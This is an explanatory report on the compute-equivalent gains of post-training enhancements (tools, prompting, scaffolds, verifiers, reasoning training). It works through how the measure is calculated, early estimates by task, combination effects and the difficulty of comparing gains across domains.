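# Do post-training gains, measured in equivalent training compute, differ between AI capabilities?

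## What is a compute-equivalent gain, and how is it calculated?

The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) measures how much a technique improves an AI model after its main training run, expressed as the increase in training compute that would have produced the same improvement. If a better prompt raises a model's test score as much as using five times the training compute would have, the prompt has a CEG of 5 on that test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues introduced the measure for language models in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). At the time, many papers presented a single technique, tested on whatever benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) suited it, and hardly anyone had tried to compare the techniques.

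The comparison matters more now. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), earlier progress came largely from bigger models, more data and more computing power in the initial training, but since January 2025 a growing share has come from later refinements and from extra computing power when models run. If those refinements help some abilities far more than others, the size of a training run becomes a poor guide to what a model can do in any particular field.

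### Training compute as a yardstick

Developers build a language model in stages. Pre-training starts with a neural network, a large set of simple units joined by adjustable connections. Developers feed it billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. The network makes predictions, and after each mistake an algorithm slightly changes the strength of the connections. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but still needs refining.

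Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For a typical language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable connection strengths) multiplied by the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) processed in training. OPT-66B, a model from 2022, has 66 billion parameters and processed about 280 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. If a developer doesn't publish those figures, outsiders can estimate compute from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, written to support the EU's AI Act, covers both methods and their weaknesses. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs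 to AI development, reports in its *Trends in AI* dashboard that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

Compute became the standard measure because performance improves regularly with it. Researchers who trained families of models at different sizes found "scaling laws", smooth curves that relate training compute to performance. More pre-training also tends to improve a model at nearly everything, whereas most other interventions improve only a few abilities.

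Gains in test scores are not directly comparable across tests. Ten percentage points on a set of competition mathematics problems may represent a much larger advance than ten points on a multiple-choice quiz, and some tests do not use percentages. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Converting each improvement into the training compute that would have produced it puts them all on the same scale.

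Lawmakers also use training compute to classify models. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB-53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the count (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) discusses why a fixed threshold is awkward, which is that people may keep finding ways to improve a model long after its training has ended, while its FLOP count hardly changes.

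Effective compute and inference compute are easy to confuse with training compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods and data. Epoch AI explains it with a graph of capability against compute. A better algorithm shifts the curve to the left, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model, as if the amount of compute had grown. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that GPT-4 had between 100,000 and one million times the effective training compute of GPT-2, or closer to ten million times when improvements made after training are included. Inference compute is the compute a model uses when someone runs it. Researchers often measure it by the token budget, which is the amount of text the model may generate while working on a problem.

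### Five kinds of enhancement

A post-training enhancement is any technique that improves a model's performance after pre-training. The phrase covers more than the stage that developers call post-training. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for instance, fine-tuning belongs to that stage, while the software that surrounds a finished model belongs to a later one, "system integration". Davidson and colleagues count both, and sort the techniques into five types:

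- Tools. Developers fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on a small and carefully chosen set of examples, so that it can call on a calculator or a web browser partway through an answer.
- Prompting. Only the text that goes into the model changes. In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt contains a few worked solutions, and the model then writes out its own intermediate steps before it answers.
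- Scaffolds. A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. AutoGPT, a popular program of 2023, prompted GPT-4 to break a goal into sub-tasks, put them in order, store them and carry them out.
- Choosing among solutions. The model attempts a problem many times and some rule selects one attempt. Under majority voting, if fifty attempts end in the answer 5 and twenty in the answer 4, the system submits 5. A reward model, which is a model trained to score outputs, can make the selection instead.
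- Data for fine-tuning. Ordinary cleaning of scientific papers often strips out the symbols and formatting that give formulas their meaning. The team behind Minerva, a mathematical model from 2022, kept them in, and fine-tuned an existing model on the result.

The types overlap. For example, a scaffold for writing software usually includes elaborate prompts, gives the model access to tools and generates several candidate programs to choose from. Safety evaluators use the same techniques for elicitation, the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can.

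The list dates from 2023, so it omits reasoning training, the most important enhancement since then. Reasoning training is reinforcement learning that rewards a model for reaching correct answers after long written reasoning. Its first widely known product was OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. Reasoning training takes more computation than most older kinds of fine-tuning, and the resulting model writes far more before it answers, but the training still fits the definition of a post-training enhancement. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* treats o1 as the enhanced version of the earlier GPT-4o and estimates how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match it.

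### The definition

Davidson and colleagues define the CEG of an enhancement on a given task in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C and measure its score on the task without the enhancement. Call the score p.
2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same compute C and with the enhancement. Call it p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model would need to reach p* without the enhancement.
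4. Divide. The CEG is C′/C.

The score can be any measure that rises with ability, such as the share of questions answered correctly or the rate at which judges prefer one model's answers to another's. It could also be a time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

The calculation has two conditions. First, both the plain model and the hypothetical larger one should be compute-optimal, meaning that the developer has divided compute between model size and quantity of data so that no smaller amount would have reached the same score. If the larger model used compute inefficiently, the enhancement would look better than it is. Second, the extra compute in step 3 must go to more of the same general pre-training, because training on practice problems for the task would itself be an enhancement.

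A CEG is also specific to the model family it was calculated from, because the relation between compute and score differs between families. A CEG of 1 means that the enhancement did not change the score, and a CEG below 1 means that it lowered the score.

### Two ways to estimate it

Step 3 is difficult because training a second, much larger model just to see where it matches the enhanced one would be very expensive. Davidson and colleagues worked from scores that other researchers had published and ran no experiments of their own. They used these scores in two main ways.

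The simpler method gives a lower bound on the CEG. Suppose a small model with the enhancement beats a larger model without it. If scores rise with compute, a model without the enhancement would need more compute than the larger model used to match that score, so the CEG must exceed the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's. For example, suppose that without the enhancement, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 40% on a test and a model trained with four times the compute scores 52%. If the smaller model scores 54% with the enhancement, the CEG is greater than 4.

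The method cannot show how much greater the CEG is than this bound. The bound cannot exceed the compute ratio between the models tested, so a paper that compares models ninefold apart in compute can show at most that the CEG is "more than 9", however good the technique. When several pairs of models qualify on one benchmark, Davidson and colleagues generally use the pair that gives the highest bound. They take the ratio as a rough estimate of the CEG itself when the small enhanced model falls just short of the large plain one.

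When there are scores for plain models at several sizes (Davidson and colleagues ask for at least three), a curve can replace the bound. The usual choice is log-linear: each tenfold increase in compute, one order of magnitude, adds the same number of points. Call that number b. It is the task's returns to scale. In symbols, with a as a constant,

p = a + b × log₁₀(C)

If the enhancement adds d points, then C′ must satisfy

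p + d = a + b × log₁₀(C′)

Subtracting one line from the other leaves d = b × log₁₀(C′/C), and so

CEG = C′/C = 10^(d/b)

In the invented case, the plain models gain 20 points for every tenfold increase in compute, so b = 20. The enhancement raises the score from 40% to 54%, so d = 14. The CEG is 10^(14/20) = 10^0.7, or about 5, which is consistent with the lower bound of 4. A plain model would need about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match the enhanced model's score.

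The same arithmetic works for any interval of compute. To calculate the CEG of one method of training a model to check mathematical solutions, Davidson and colleagues used two models that differed by about 200-fold in compute and 20 points in score. The method added 8 points, so they estimated its CEG as 200^(8/20), or roughly 8.

Because d/b is an exponent, modest changes in the scores have a large effect on the CEG. If the invented enhancement had added 28 points instead of 14, its CEG would have been 25 instead of 10.

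A straight line cannot fit scores indefinitely on a test that stops at 100%. For its work on reasoning models, Epoch AI instead fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens near the top and bottom, and used it to find C′. As before, C′ is the compute at which the plain models' curve reaches the enhanced model's score.

One can also measure how much compute the enhancement saves at an equal score. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) does this for pre-training methods. It defines a function f(C) such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C.

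If the curves with and without the enhancement are parallel on a logarithmic scale of compute, both versions of the question have the same answer. Otherwise, the answers differ. Suppose that in the invented example, the enhanced models gain 25 points per tenfold increase in compute while the plain ones gain 20. A plain model still needs five times the compute to match the enhanced score of 54%, but an enhanced model could reach the plain score of 40% with 3.6 times less compute. Both figures are correct, but mixing the two measures would make a comparison wrong.

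### What an enhancement costs

The CEG measures only an enhancement's benefit, so two enhancements with the same CEG can require very different amounts of compute. Davidson and colleagues distinguish the one-time compute for any additional training from the additional inference compute needed each time the model is used.

Chain-of-thought prompting needs no training but can increase the inference compute for each answer about tenfold, because the model writes much more. Teaching a model to use a calculator and a search engine took around 0.1% of its pre-training compute and did not increase its inference compute. A system that generates 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and has a second model of the same size rate each one uses about 200 times the inference compute of a single attempt. Whether training or inference compute matters more depends on the purpose. A 200-fold increase in inference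 compute hardly matters to somebody who wants to demonstrate once that a model can break into a server, but it matters a lot to a company that answers millions of queries a day.

Reasoning training has increased both the compute used in post-training and the compute needed per use. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that until about September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for everything after it. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that reasoning training for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 20% as much compute as pre-training its base model. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* argues from OpenAI's benchmark results that compute per use will matter even more, because a gain that takes 100 times as much inference compute would typically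 take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

### A different value on every task

Both numbers in the exponent depend on the task. The gain d varies because an enhancement can help with some tasks and not others. A calculator, for example, adds many points on arithmetic and none on translation. The number of points added by tenfold compute also varies. An enhancement that adds 14 points has a CEG of 100 if tenfold compute adds 7 points, about 5 if it adds 20, and just over 2 if it adds 40.

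The CEG of a prompt, a scaffold or a course of reasoning training therefore depends on the task. The same enhancement can be worth a hundredfold increase in training compute on one task and nothing on another. The question for this report is whether the values for mathematics, software, hacking, biology and persuasion are similar or differ by orders of magnitude.

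## How large were the first estimates, and did they already differ by task?

The first estimates were large, and they varied widely by task. Davidson and colleagues found that most of the enhancements they reviewed had a CEG above 5 and some had one above 20, while fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of pre-training compute. For one enhancement, estimates ranged from about 1 on some tests to over 3,900 on another.

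The estimates describe models from 2020 to 2023, such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. For each enhancement, Davidson and colleagues relied mainly on one paper, usually by the team that had invented it. Such teams may choose tests that favor their method, so the estimates are probably too high. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate and put more weight on the whole collection, which indicated that cheap techniques could match a ten- or hundredfold increase in pre-training compute.

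The table gives their main results. Training compute for each enhancement is a share of pre-training compute, and compute per use is a multiple of the inference compute that the model needs without it.

| Enhancement | Task | CEG | Training cost | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five tools (Toolformer) | Facts, arithmetic, dates | over 20 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Five tools (Toolformer) | General questions, with a search engine | over 7 | 0.1% | 1 |
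| Five tools (Toolformer) | Questions in foreign languages | about 1 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Web browser (WebGPT) | Questions that need long answers | about 13 | 0.01% | 1 |
| Text retrieval (RETRO) | Predicting Wikipedia articles | 43 | under 3.3% | under 1.1 |
| Text retrieval (RETRO) | Predicting web pages | 8 to 17 | under 3.3% | under 1.1 |
| Text retrieval (RETRO) | Predicting news summaries | about 1 | under 3.3% | under 1.1 |
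| Solved examples in the prompt | SuperGLUE, a mix of language tests | over 26 | none | 5 to 50 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Everyday physics, questions in conversation | about 2 | none | 5 to 50 |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | Some sets of school mathematics | about 9 | none | 10 |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | A letter puzzle | over 67 | none | 10 |
| Agent scaffold (LATS) | Short programming problems | over 10 | none | 80 |
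| Verifier | School mathematics | over 26 | 0.05% | 200 |
| Step-by-step feedback for a verifier | Competition mathematics | about 8 | 0.001% | 1 |
| Training and selection methods (AlphaCode) | Competitive programming | about 6 | 0.45% | under 2 |
| Cleaned scientific papers (Minerva) | Science questions | about 5 | 10% | 1 |
| Cleaned scientific papers (Minerva) | Mathematics | over 67 | 10% | 1 |
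| Explanations from a larger model (Orca) | A range of tests | about 10 | 2.5% | 1 |
| Coding puzzles that the model wrote itself | Programming | over 22 | 0.04% | 1 |
| Human demonstrations and preferences (InstructGPT) | Following instructions | over 3,900 | 0.31% | 1 |
| Human demonstrations and preferences (InstructGPT) | Truthfulness, summaries | over 130 | 0.31% | 1 |
| Human demonstrations and preferences (InstructGPT) | Many other language tests | about 1 | 0.31% | 1 |

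In the table, "over" marks a lower bound. The figure 26 appears twice because both comparisons used the same two sizes of GPT-3, and 67 appears twice because both used the smallest and largest versions of PaLM. So a verifier and a few solved examples may have very different CEGs, even though both are listed as "over 26".

The table covers mathematics and software but not hacking, biology or persuasion. Davidson and colleagues described an agent that planned and ran chemical syntheses on laboratory hardware, and another that drafted a phishing email, but they could not estimate a CEG for either. A plain language model cannot operate a laboratory robot, so no amount of pre-training compute would match the scaffold.

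### Tools and retrieval

In *Toolformer* (2023), researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with about 6 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator and a calendar. They compared the result with plain GPT-J and with two larger models, OPT-66B and GPT-3, which had used about 7 and 20 times GPT-J's training compute.

On T-REx, a set of statements that each have a missing fact, Toolformer scored 53.5% and GPT-3 39.8%. On MAWPS, a set of arithmetic word problems, Toolformer scored 44.0% and GPT-3 19.8%. The CEG on both is therefore above 20. Most of the gain in arithmetic came from the calculator. With its tools switched off, Toolformer scored 15.0% on MAWPS, compared with 9.9% for GPT-J without the fine-tuning.

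On general questions, where Toolformer had to rely on its search engine, it beat OPT-66B but lost to GPT-3, so the CEG is above 7 and probably below 20. The search engine often returned irrelevant results, and the model could not rephrase its query and try again.

The task with no gain, which Davidson and colleagues describe as translation, was question answering. The model read a passage in English and a question in another language. The translator helped a little, raising the score in German, for example, from 11.9% to 13.5%. But plain GPT-J had scored 16.5%, because the fine-tuning, which used mostly ordinary web text, had hurt the model's German more than the translator helped.

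The result for dates is harder to interpret. Toolformer scored 27.3% on questions such as what day of the week it was 30 days ago. GPT-3 scored 0.8%, less than plain GPT-J's 3.9%. A model without a calendar has no access to today's date, however large it is, so "over 20" is true here but is a poor measure of how useful the calendar is.

Retrieval gives a model a database of text to consult as it predicts the next words. RETRO lets developers add retrieval to a finished model by training a small number of extra parameters. On Wikipedia articles, a 172-million-parameter model with retrieval predicted text better than a 7.5-billion-parameter model without it, which gives the CEG of 43. Retrieval made almost no difference on news summaries or on a test of guessing a passage's last word.

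*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021), the paper that introduced RETRO, explains the pattern for models that had retrieval from the start of training. The database contained many web pages that resembled the Wikipedia articles or shared text with them, so the model could copy from those pages. A news summary contains only information from the article it summarises, which the model has already been given, so retrieval had nothing useful to add.

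In another experiment in the paper, a model without retrieval had a perplexity of 21.5 on the Wikipedia test (lower is better). Retrieval from Wikipedia alone reduced it to 18.5, and retrieval from the full database of 1.8 trillion tokens reduced it to 3.2, partly because that database contained fragments of the test. The estimate of 43 therefore partly reflects this overlap.

### Prompts

The gains from chain-of-thought prompting differed greatly between tasks. The method requires no training, so these differences cannot come from the choice of training data. The main estimates use PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. On two sets of school mathematics problems, the prompt improved the 62-billion-parameter model more than scaling it up to 540 billion would have, which implies a CEG of about 9. Gains on other mathematics sets were smaller. On a puzzle where the model must give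 the last letters of the words in a name, the prompt improved the 8-billion-parameter model more than scaling it up to 540 billion would have, so the CEG was over 67.

The PaLM estimate for chain-of-thought prompting is probably too high. The largest PaLM model had seen too little text for its size, so it scored lower than a well-trained model with the same compute would have. Davidson and colleagues therefore made a second set of estimates in an appendix, using newer Anthropic models with 52 and 175 billion parameters. On seven tests of knowledge, common sense and logic, the CEG of chain-of-thought prompting was only 1.2 to 2. An eighth test, of algebra problems, gave a meaningless result because the larger model scored lower than the smaller one, although the prompt added more than ten points to the larger model's score. The newer estimates are lower partly because the models were better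 trained and partly because most of the tests involved little mathematics.

Recent experiments show a similar pattern across tasks, though they measure gains in percentage points rather than CEGs. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) tested 36 models. They compared chain-of-thought prompts with requests for the answer alone. Among the smaller open-weight models, the one-third with the largest gains improved by 69 points on school mathematics, 56 on competition mathematics and 26 on a collection of logic and language tasks. On HotpotQA, which requires facts from several Wikipedia pages, the median gain was 0.7 points.

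They also found a problem with the usual baseline. Many models write out their reasoning even when the prompt asks for the answer alone, so the baseline score already includes some of the benefit of chain-of-thought. To prevent this, the researchers used a forced baseline, in which they began the model's answer and cut it off after a few words. One commercial model, with its reasoning mode switched off, gained 2.7 points from chain-of-thought on competition mathematics under the usual baseline and 16.0 under the forced one. If the returns to scale were the same under both baselines, the exponent in the CEG would be about six times as large under the forced baseline, and a CEG of 2 would become one of about 60.

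The old estimates may not apply to models with reasoning training. These models write out their steps unprompted, and according to *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026), it is unclear whether they still benefit from traditional chain-of-thought prompts.

### Following instructions

InstructGPT has the widest range in the table. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first fine-tuned GPT-3 on human-written answers. They then trained a reward model to predict which of several answers people would prefer, and used it to train GPT-3 further by reinforcement learning. Human judges preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

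Davidson and colleagues split this gain into two parts. Fine-tuning on the written answers raised the model's win rate with the judges more than making the model 30 times larger would have. Reinforcement learning then raised it more than a further 130-fold increase in size would have. Multiplying the two gives a 3,900-fold increase. Davidson and colleagues consider this figure too optimistic because the reinforcement learning was designed to raise this same win rate.

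The small InstructGPT model also beat the largest GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness and two tests of summarising, which gives a CEG of over 130 on those tests. Many other language tests showed little or no gain. Ouyang and colleagues found that scores fell on some tests of reading comprehension, common sense and French-to-English translation, which means a CEG below 1. They greatly reduced these losses by mixing ordinary pre-training text into the reinforcement learning.

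A large part of the gain probably came from getting the model to answer requests instead of continuing the text. GPT-3 had learned to continue web pages, and making it bigger only makes it better at that. A modest amount of training on human answers changed the kind of text it produced, which helped enormously with following instructions but hardly at all on tests where the task was already clear.

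### Two estimates worked through

The verifier estimate uses the lower-bound method. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, worked with GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps each. The estimate has four steps:

1. The team fine-tuned two GPT-3 models, with about 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, on 7,500 of the problems and their solutions. These are the models without the enhancement.
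2. A 6-billion-parameter model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem. A second model of the same size, the verifier, learned to predict which of them had reached the right answer.
3. On new problems, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the system submitted the one that the verifier rated highest. This system scored higher than the 175-billion-parameter model without a verifier.
4. Every GPT-3 model had processed 300 billion tokens, so the ratio of training compute equals the ratio of parameters, about 26. The CEG must be greater than that.

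The ratio of model sizes is 26 using the smaller GPT-3 model's exact size of 6.7 billion parameters, and 29 using the rounded figure of 6 billion. Cobbe and colleagues compared the gain to a 30-fold increase in model size. The method used 7,500 problems with 100 solutions of about 200 tokens each, for a total of about 150 million tokens, or 0.05% of what GPT-3 processed in pre-training.

The baseline was already strong, because the models without a verifier had been fine-tuned on the same problems, wrote out their steps and used a calculator. But larger models improved so slowly on this test that almost any good technique would have had a high CEG. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated a straight line and estimated that fine-tuning alone would need a model with 10¹⁶ parameters, nearly 60,000 times the size of GPT-3, to solve 80% of the problems.

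An ordinary verifier learns from final answers, so it also learns to accept solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. The estimate for step-by-step feedback is based on *Let's Verify Step by Step*, in which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained verifiers on judgements of each step instead. For a controlled comparison, they used small models and took the judgements from a large verifier based on GPT-4 rather than from people.

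Davidson and colleagues estimated the CEG from three numbers in the results. The small verifier scored 52% with feedback on outcomes and about 8 points more with feedback on steps. A large verifier with feedback on outcomes, built on a model with 200 times as much pre-training compute, scored 72%. Since 200 times the compute added 20 points, the 8-point gain from feedback on steps corresponds to a CEG of 200^(8/20), or about 8.

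Only two scores determine the line behind this estimate, and the result is sensitive to small errors. A gain of 6 points would give a CEG of about 5, and a gain of 10 points about 14. Among the large models, the verifier with feedback on steps scored 78%, 6 points more than the one with feedback on outcomes, although the two had different training data. Lightman and colleagues tested two kinds of outcome feedback, and Davidson and colleagues used the one with the better scores as the baseline, which lowers the CEG.

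Even this narrow technique helped more in some subjects than in others. When Lightman and colleagues tested the large verifiers on recent exam questions, feedback on steps added 18 points over feedback on outcomes in calculus, 11 in chemistry, 9 in physics and 4 in a mathematics competition. Each test had only 45 to 84 questions.

The compute figure of 0.001% excludes human work. The large verifier needed 800,000 human judgements of individual steps, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

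### Do the gains multiply?

Developers normally use several enhancements at once, so the combined gain matters more than any single row of the table. On a test where scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, multiplying the CEGs gives the correct combined CEG if the points gained together equal the sum of the separate gains. For example, if tenfold compute adds 20 points, an enhancement that adds 14 points on its own has a CEG of about 5. Two such enhancements have a combined CEG of about 25 if they add 28 points together, but only 10 if they add 20.

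Davidson and colleagues suspected that the combined gain from several enhancements is usually well below the product of their individual gains, since multiplying even a few of their estimates gives an enormous number. One likely reason is that enhancements overlap. For example, a calculator and a chain-of-thought prompt correct some of the same arithmetic errors, so adding the second fixes fewer errors than it would alone.

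AlphaCode, a competitive programming system, is one of the few for which a team published scores as it added techniques one at a time. Six techniques together raised the share of problems solved from 6.7% to 12.2% with 1,000 candidate programs per problem. Two of them produced nearly all of the improvement, and three slightly lowered the score.

However, the highest CEGs in the review came from combinations of techniques, including those used in InstructGPT and WebGPT. WebGPT's browser alone had a CEG of about 13. When the model also wrote several answers and a reward model chose the best, the CEG was over 220, though on a different test. Minerva's combination of cleaned data and majority voting produced even higher figures, which are hard to believe. Davidson and colleagues doubted each of these estimates too much to conclude that combinations work especially well.

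The existing data could not settle the matter because few papers reported scores for each enhancement alone and for all of them together. Davidson and colleagues called for controlled experiments with different combinations of enhancements. They also wanted to know whether the total gain has a ceiling and how broad that gain would be. A model with many narrow enhancements might improve across most fields, which would make the gains less uneven than the table suggests.

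### SaferAI's forecast

Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate the total anyway in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*. They made the estimate for SaferAI, which assesses the risks of advanced AI, and were concerned about models that are stolen or that anyone can download. Nobody can recall such a model, and each new enhancement for it makes it more capable.

They took most of their estimates from Davidson and colleagues, added some of their own, and reduced each one to a value for an imaginary "average task". An enhancement that helped with only one of five kinds of task, for example, might count for a fifth of its CEG. They then guessed how well each enhancement would combine with earlier ones, using an exponent between 0 (adds nothing) and 1 (multiplies in full). Among the tools, they gave WebGPT a CEG of 8, RETRO a CEG of 2 with an exponent of 0.2, and Toolformer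 a CEG of 7 with an exponent of 0.3. The combined CEG is 8 × 2^0.2 × 7^0.3, or about 16, compared with 112 if the gains multiplied in full.

They combined the five kinds of enhancement in a similar way. The largest total counts in full, the next is raised to the power of 0.6, the one after that to the power of 0.36, and so on. With the totals in their table, this formula gives a combined CEG of about 45,000. Multiplying the totals in full would give more than 800 million, so the guesses about overlap affect the result far more than any single estimate does.

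The total CEG grew an estimated tenfold each year. With other plausible exponents, the yearly increase ranged from about 4-fold to 40-fold. Lifland and colleagues rightly asked readers not to take the number too seriously. The inputs were rough, and the table has at least one unexplained jump, where the total for fine-tuning data rises from 30 to 134 with a technique they had judged to add nothing.

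One of their calculations bears directly on whether gains multiply. ReAct is a scaffold in which a model alternates between reasoning and actions such as searches. LATS is a more elaborate scaffold that explores many possible sequences of actions and backs out of the bad ones. On HotpotQA, ReAct added 9 points to GPT-3.5's score, LATS added 39, and the two together added 49. The corresponding CEGs are about 4, 400 and 1,800, so the combination did slightly better than full multiplication, although Lifland and colleagues had expected LATS to make ReAct almost redundant. This is a single test that suits scaffolds unusually well, and the conversion from points to compute rests on only two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

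Their additional estimates show that CEG also depends on the model and the method. OctoPack, which fine-tunes models on records of software changes, had a CEG of about 4 for some models and about 80 for others on the same programming test. Majority voting, which sounds similar to a verifier, had a CEG of only 1.4 to 2 on five tests of mathematics and science.

By the end of the project, Lifland and colleagues doubted that an average across tasks was worth forecasting, and they had reservations about the CEG itself. They recommended holding the base model fixed, adding enhancements one at a time and in combination, and recording the scores directly. For risk assessment, they wanted these experiments to test dangerous capabilities, which the published estimates had not covered.

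## Can compute-equivalent gains in different domains be compared?

Compute-equivalent gains (CEGs) in two domains are comparable only if researchers tested the same models with the same enhancement in both, and measured how much extra training compute helps in each. Few published estimates meet these conditions. If the conditions aren't met, the difference between a CEG of 1,000 in one domain and 3 in another may reflect the tests, the baselines or the shape of a fitted curve more than the enhancement.

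### Two ways to get a large number

A CEG can be high because an enhancement helps a lot or because extra compute helps little. Suppose an enhancement adds 12 points on both a coding test and a persuasive writing test, while each tenfold increase in training compute adds 24 points on the coding test but only 4 on the writing test. The CEG is then 10^(12/24), or about 3, for coding and 10^(12/4), or 1,000, for writing.

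The CEG for writing is also much less certain than the CEG for coding. If ten times the compute actually raises scores by one point more or less than measured, the CEG for coding stays between 3.0 and 3.3, while the CEG for writing could be anywhere from 250 to 10,000. If more compute doesn't raise scores on a test, no amount of it would match the enhancement, so the CEG is infinite.

Davidson and colleagues warn that a high CEG may only show that more compute doesn't improve scores on that test. The figure of 1,000 is still useful for judging whether a limit on training compute would hold back persuasive writing, since it means a cheap enhancement does as much as a thousandfold increase in compute. But it doesn't measure which ability improved more. For that, readers need both numbers behind the ratio, the points gained from the enhancement and the points gained from tenfold compute.

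### Minerva

The strangest estimates in the 2023 review are for Minerva, the version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on 118 gigabytes of carefully cleaned scientific papers. Davidson and colleagues estimated its compute-equivalent gain (CEG) on four tests in two ways: by comparing pairs of models directly, and by fitting a straight line to the scores of the PaLM models without this fine-tuning against the logarithm of compute.

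| Test | Direct comparison | Fitted line | Fitted line, with majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | over 67 | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses (university course problems) | over 67 | 67 | 2,400 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | below 9 | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics questions) | below 9 | 5 | 12 |

Minerva with 8 billion parameters beat plain PaLM with 540 billion on the two harder tests, although PaLM had used 67 times as much training compute. On the two easier tests, Minerva with 62 billion parameters scored slightly below the same PaLM model, which had used nine times as much training compute as this larger Minerva.

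The figure of 1,700 depends on extending the line far beyond the largest PaLM model to reach Minerva's score, since the PaLM models covered only a 67-fold range of compute. Davidson and colleagues found some of the results implausibly high and suspected that a straight line was the wrong shape. Scores on a hard test often follow an S-curve, rising slowly while models fail at nearly everything and faster later. A line fitted to the slow part underestimates how much extra compute would raise scores.

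A modest error in the slope would change the CEG greatly. If the true returns to scale on MATH were one and a half times what the line implies, the CEG would fall from 1,700 to about 140, which is still consistent with the direct comparison. The lower bound of 67 is therefore the better number to use.

It also helps to compare the logarithms of CEGs. Minerva's fine-tuning was equivalent to increasing training compute by 3.2 orders of magnitude on MATH and 0.7 on GSM8K. These logarithms differ by a factor of less than five, while the CEGs differ by a factor of 340. Taking logarithms does not correct a bad fit, but it keeps a small error from looking like an enormous difference between tasks.

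Both of those tests cover mathematics, yet they give different CEGs for the same enhancement on the same family of models. Whether mathematics or biology shows the larger gain could therefore depend on which mathematics test the researchers chose.

### The gain changes with scale

Some enhancements work much better on large models. Chain-of-thought prompting usually helps them more, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools. Davidson and colleagues calculated each CEG at the scale of the models in the original paper, without extrapolating, so their estimates come from models of very different sizes. Two domains could have different CEGs simply because one team used a model with 6 billion parameters and the other used one with 175 billion.

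The clearest measurements of this effect come from pre-training. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models, with at most 29 million parameters, using either the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, or the LSTM, the older design it replaced. They then measured how much compute each design needed to reach the same prediction error. Epoch AI, apparently working from an earlier version of the paper, reports that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. In the revised paper, the advantage is 7.9 times at a high level of error and 29 times at a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate an advantage of about 77 times at the scale of models from 2017.

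*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives a single compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 for the Transformer over older designs (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7). If the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, no single figure can be right at every scale.

The growth follows from the slopes of the two curves. Gundlach and colleagues found that the avoidable part of the error falls in proportion to C^(−0.093) for the Transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where C is training compute. The compute that a developer saves by switching then grows as

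C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = C^0.28

so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

With curves like these, measuring one domain's gain as "compute saved" and another's as "more compute needed" can create a false difference between them. According to the fitted curves, a Transformer could match an LSTM trained with 10¹⁷ FLOP using about 14 times less compute, but an LSTM would need about 37 times more compute to match a Transformer trained with 10¹⁷ FLOP.

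Whether CEG grows at all can depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which are Transformers that use only part of their network for each token. The CEG of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers, assuming that their advantage over ordinary Transformers doesn't depend on scale.

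These results rely on long extrapolations from very small models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods available in 2023 were 3,360 times as efficient as the LSTM at that year's typical scale. When they made the gap between the two slopes 25% larger or smaller, holding the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. The increase within the range they tested is much better supported than any figure for a modern model.

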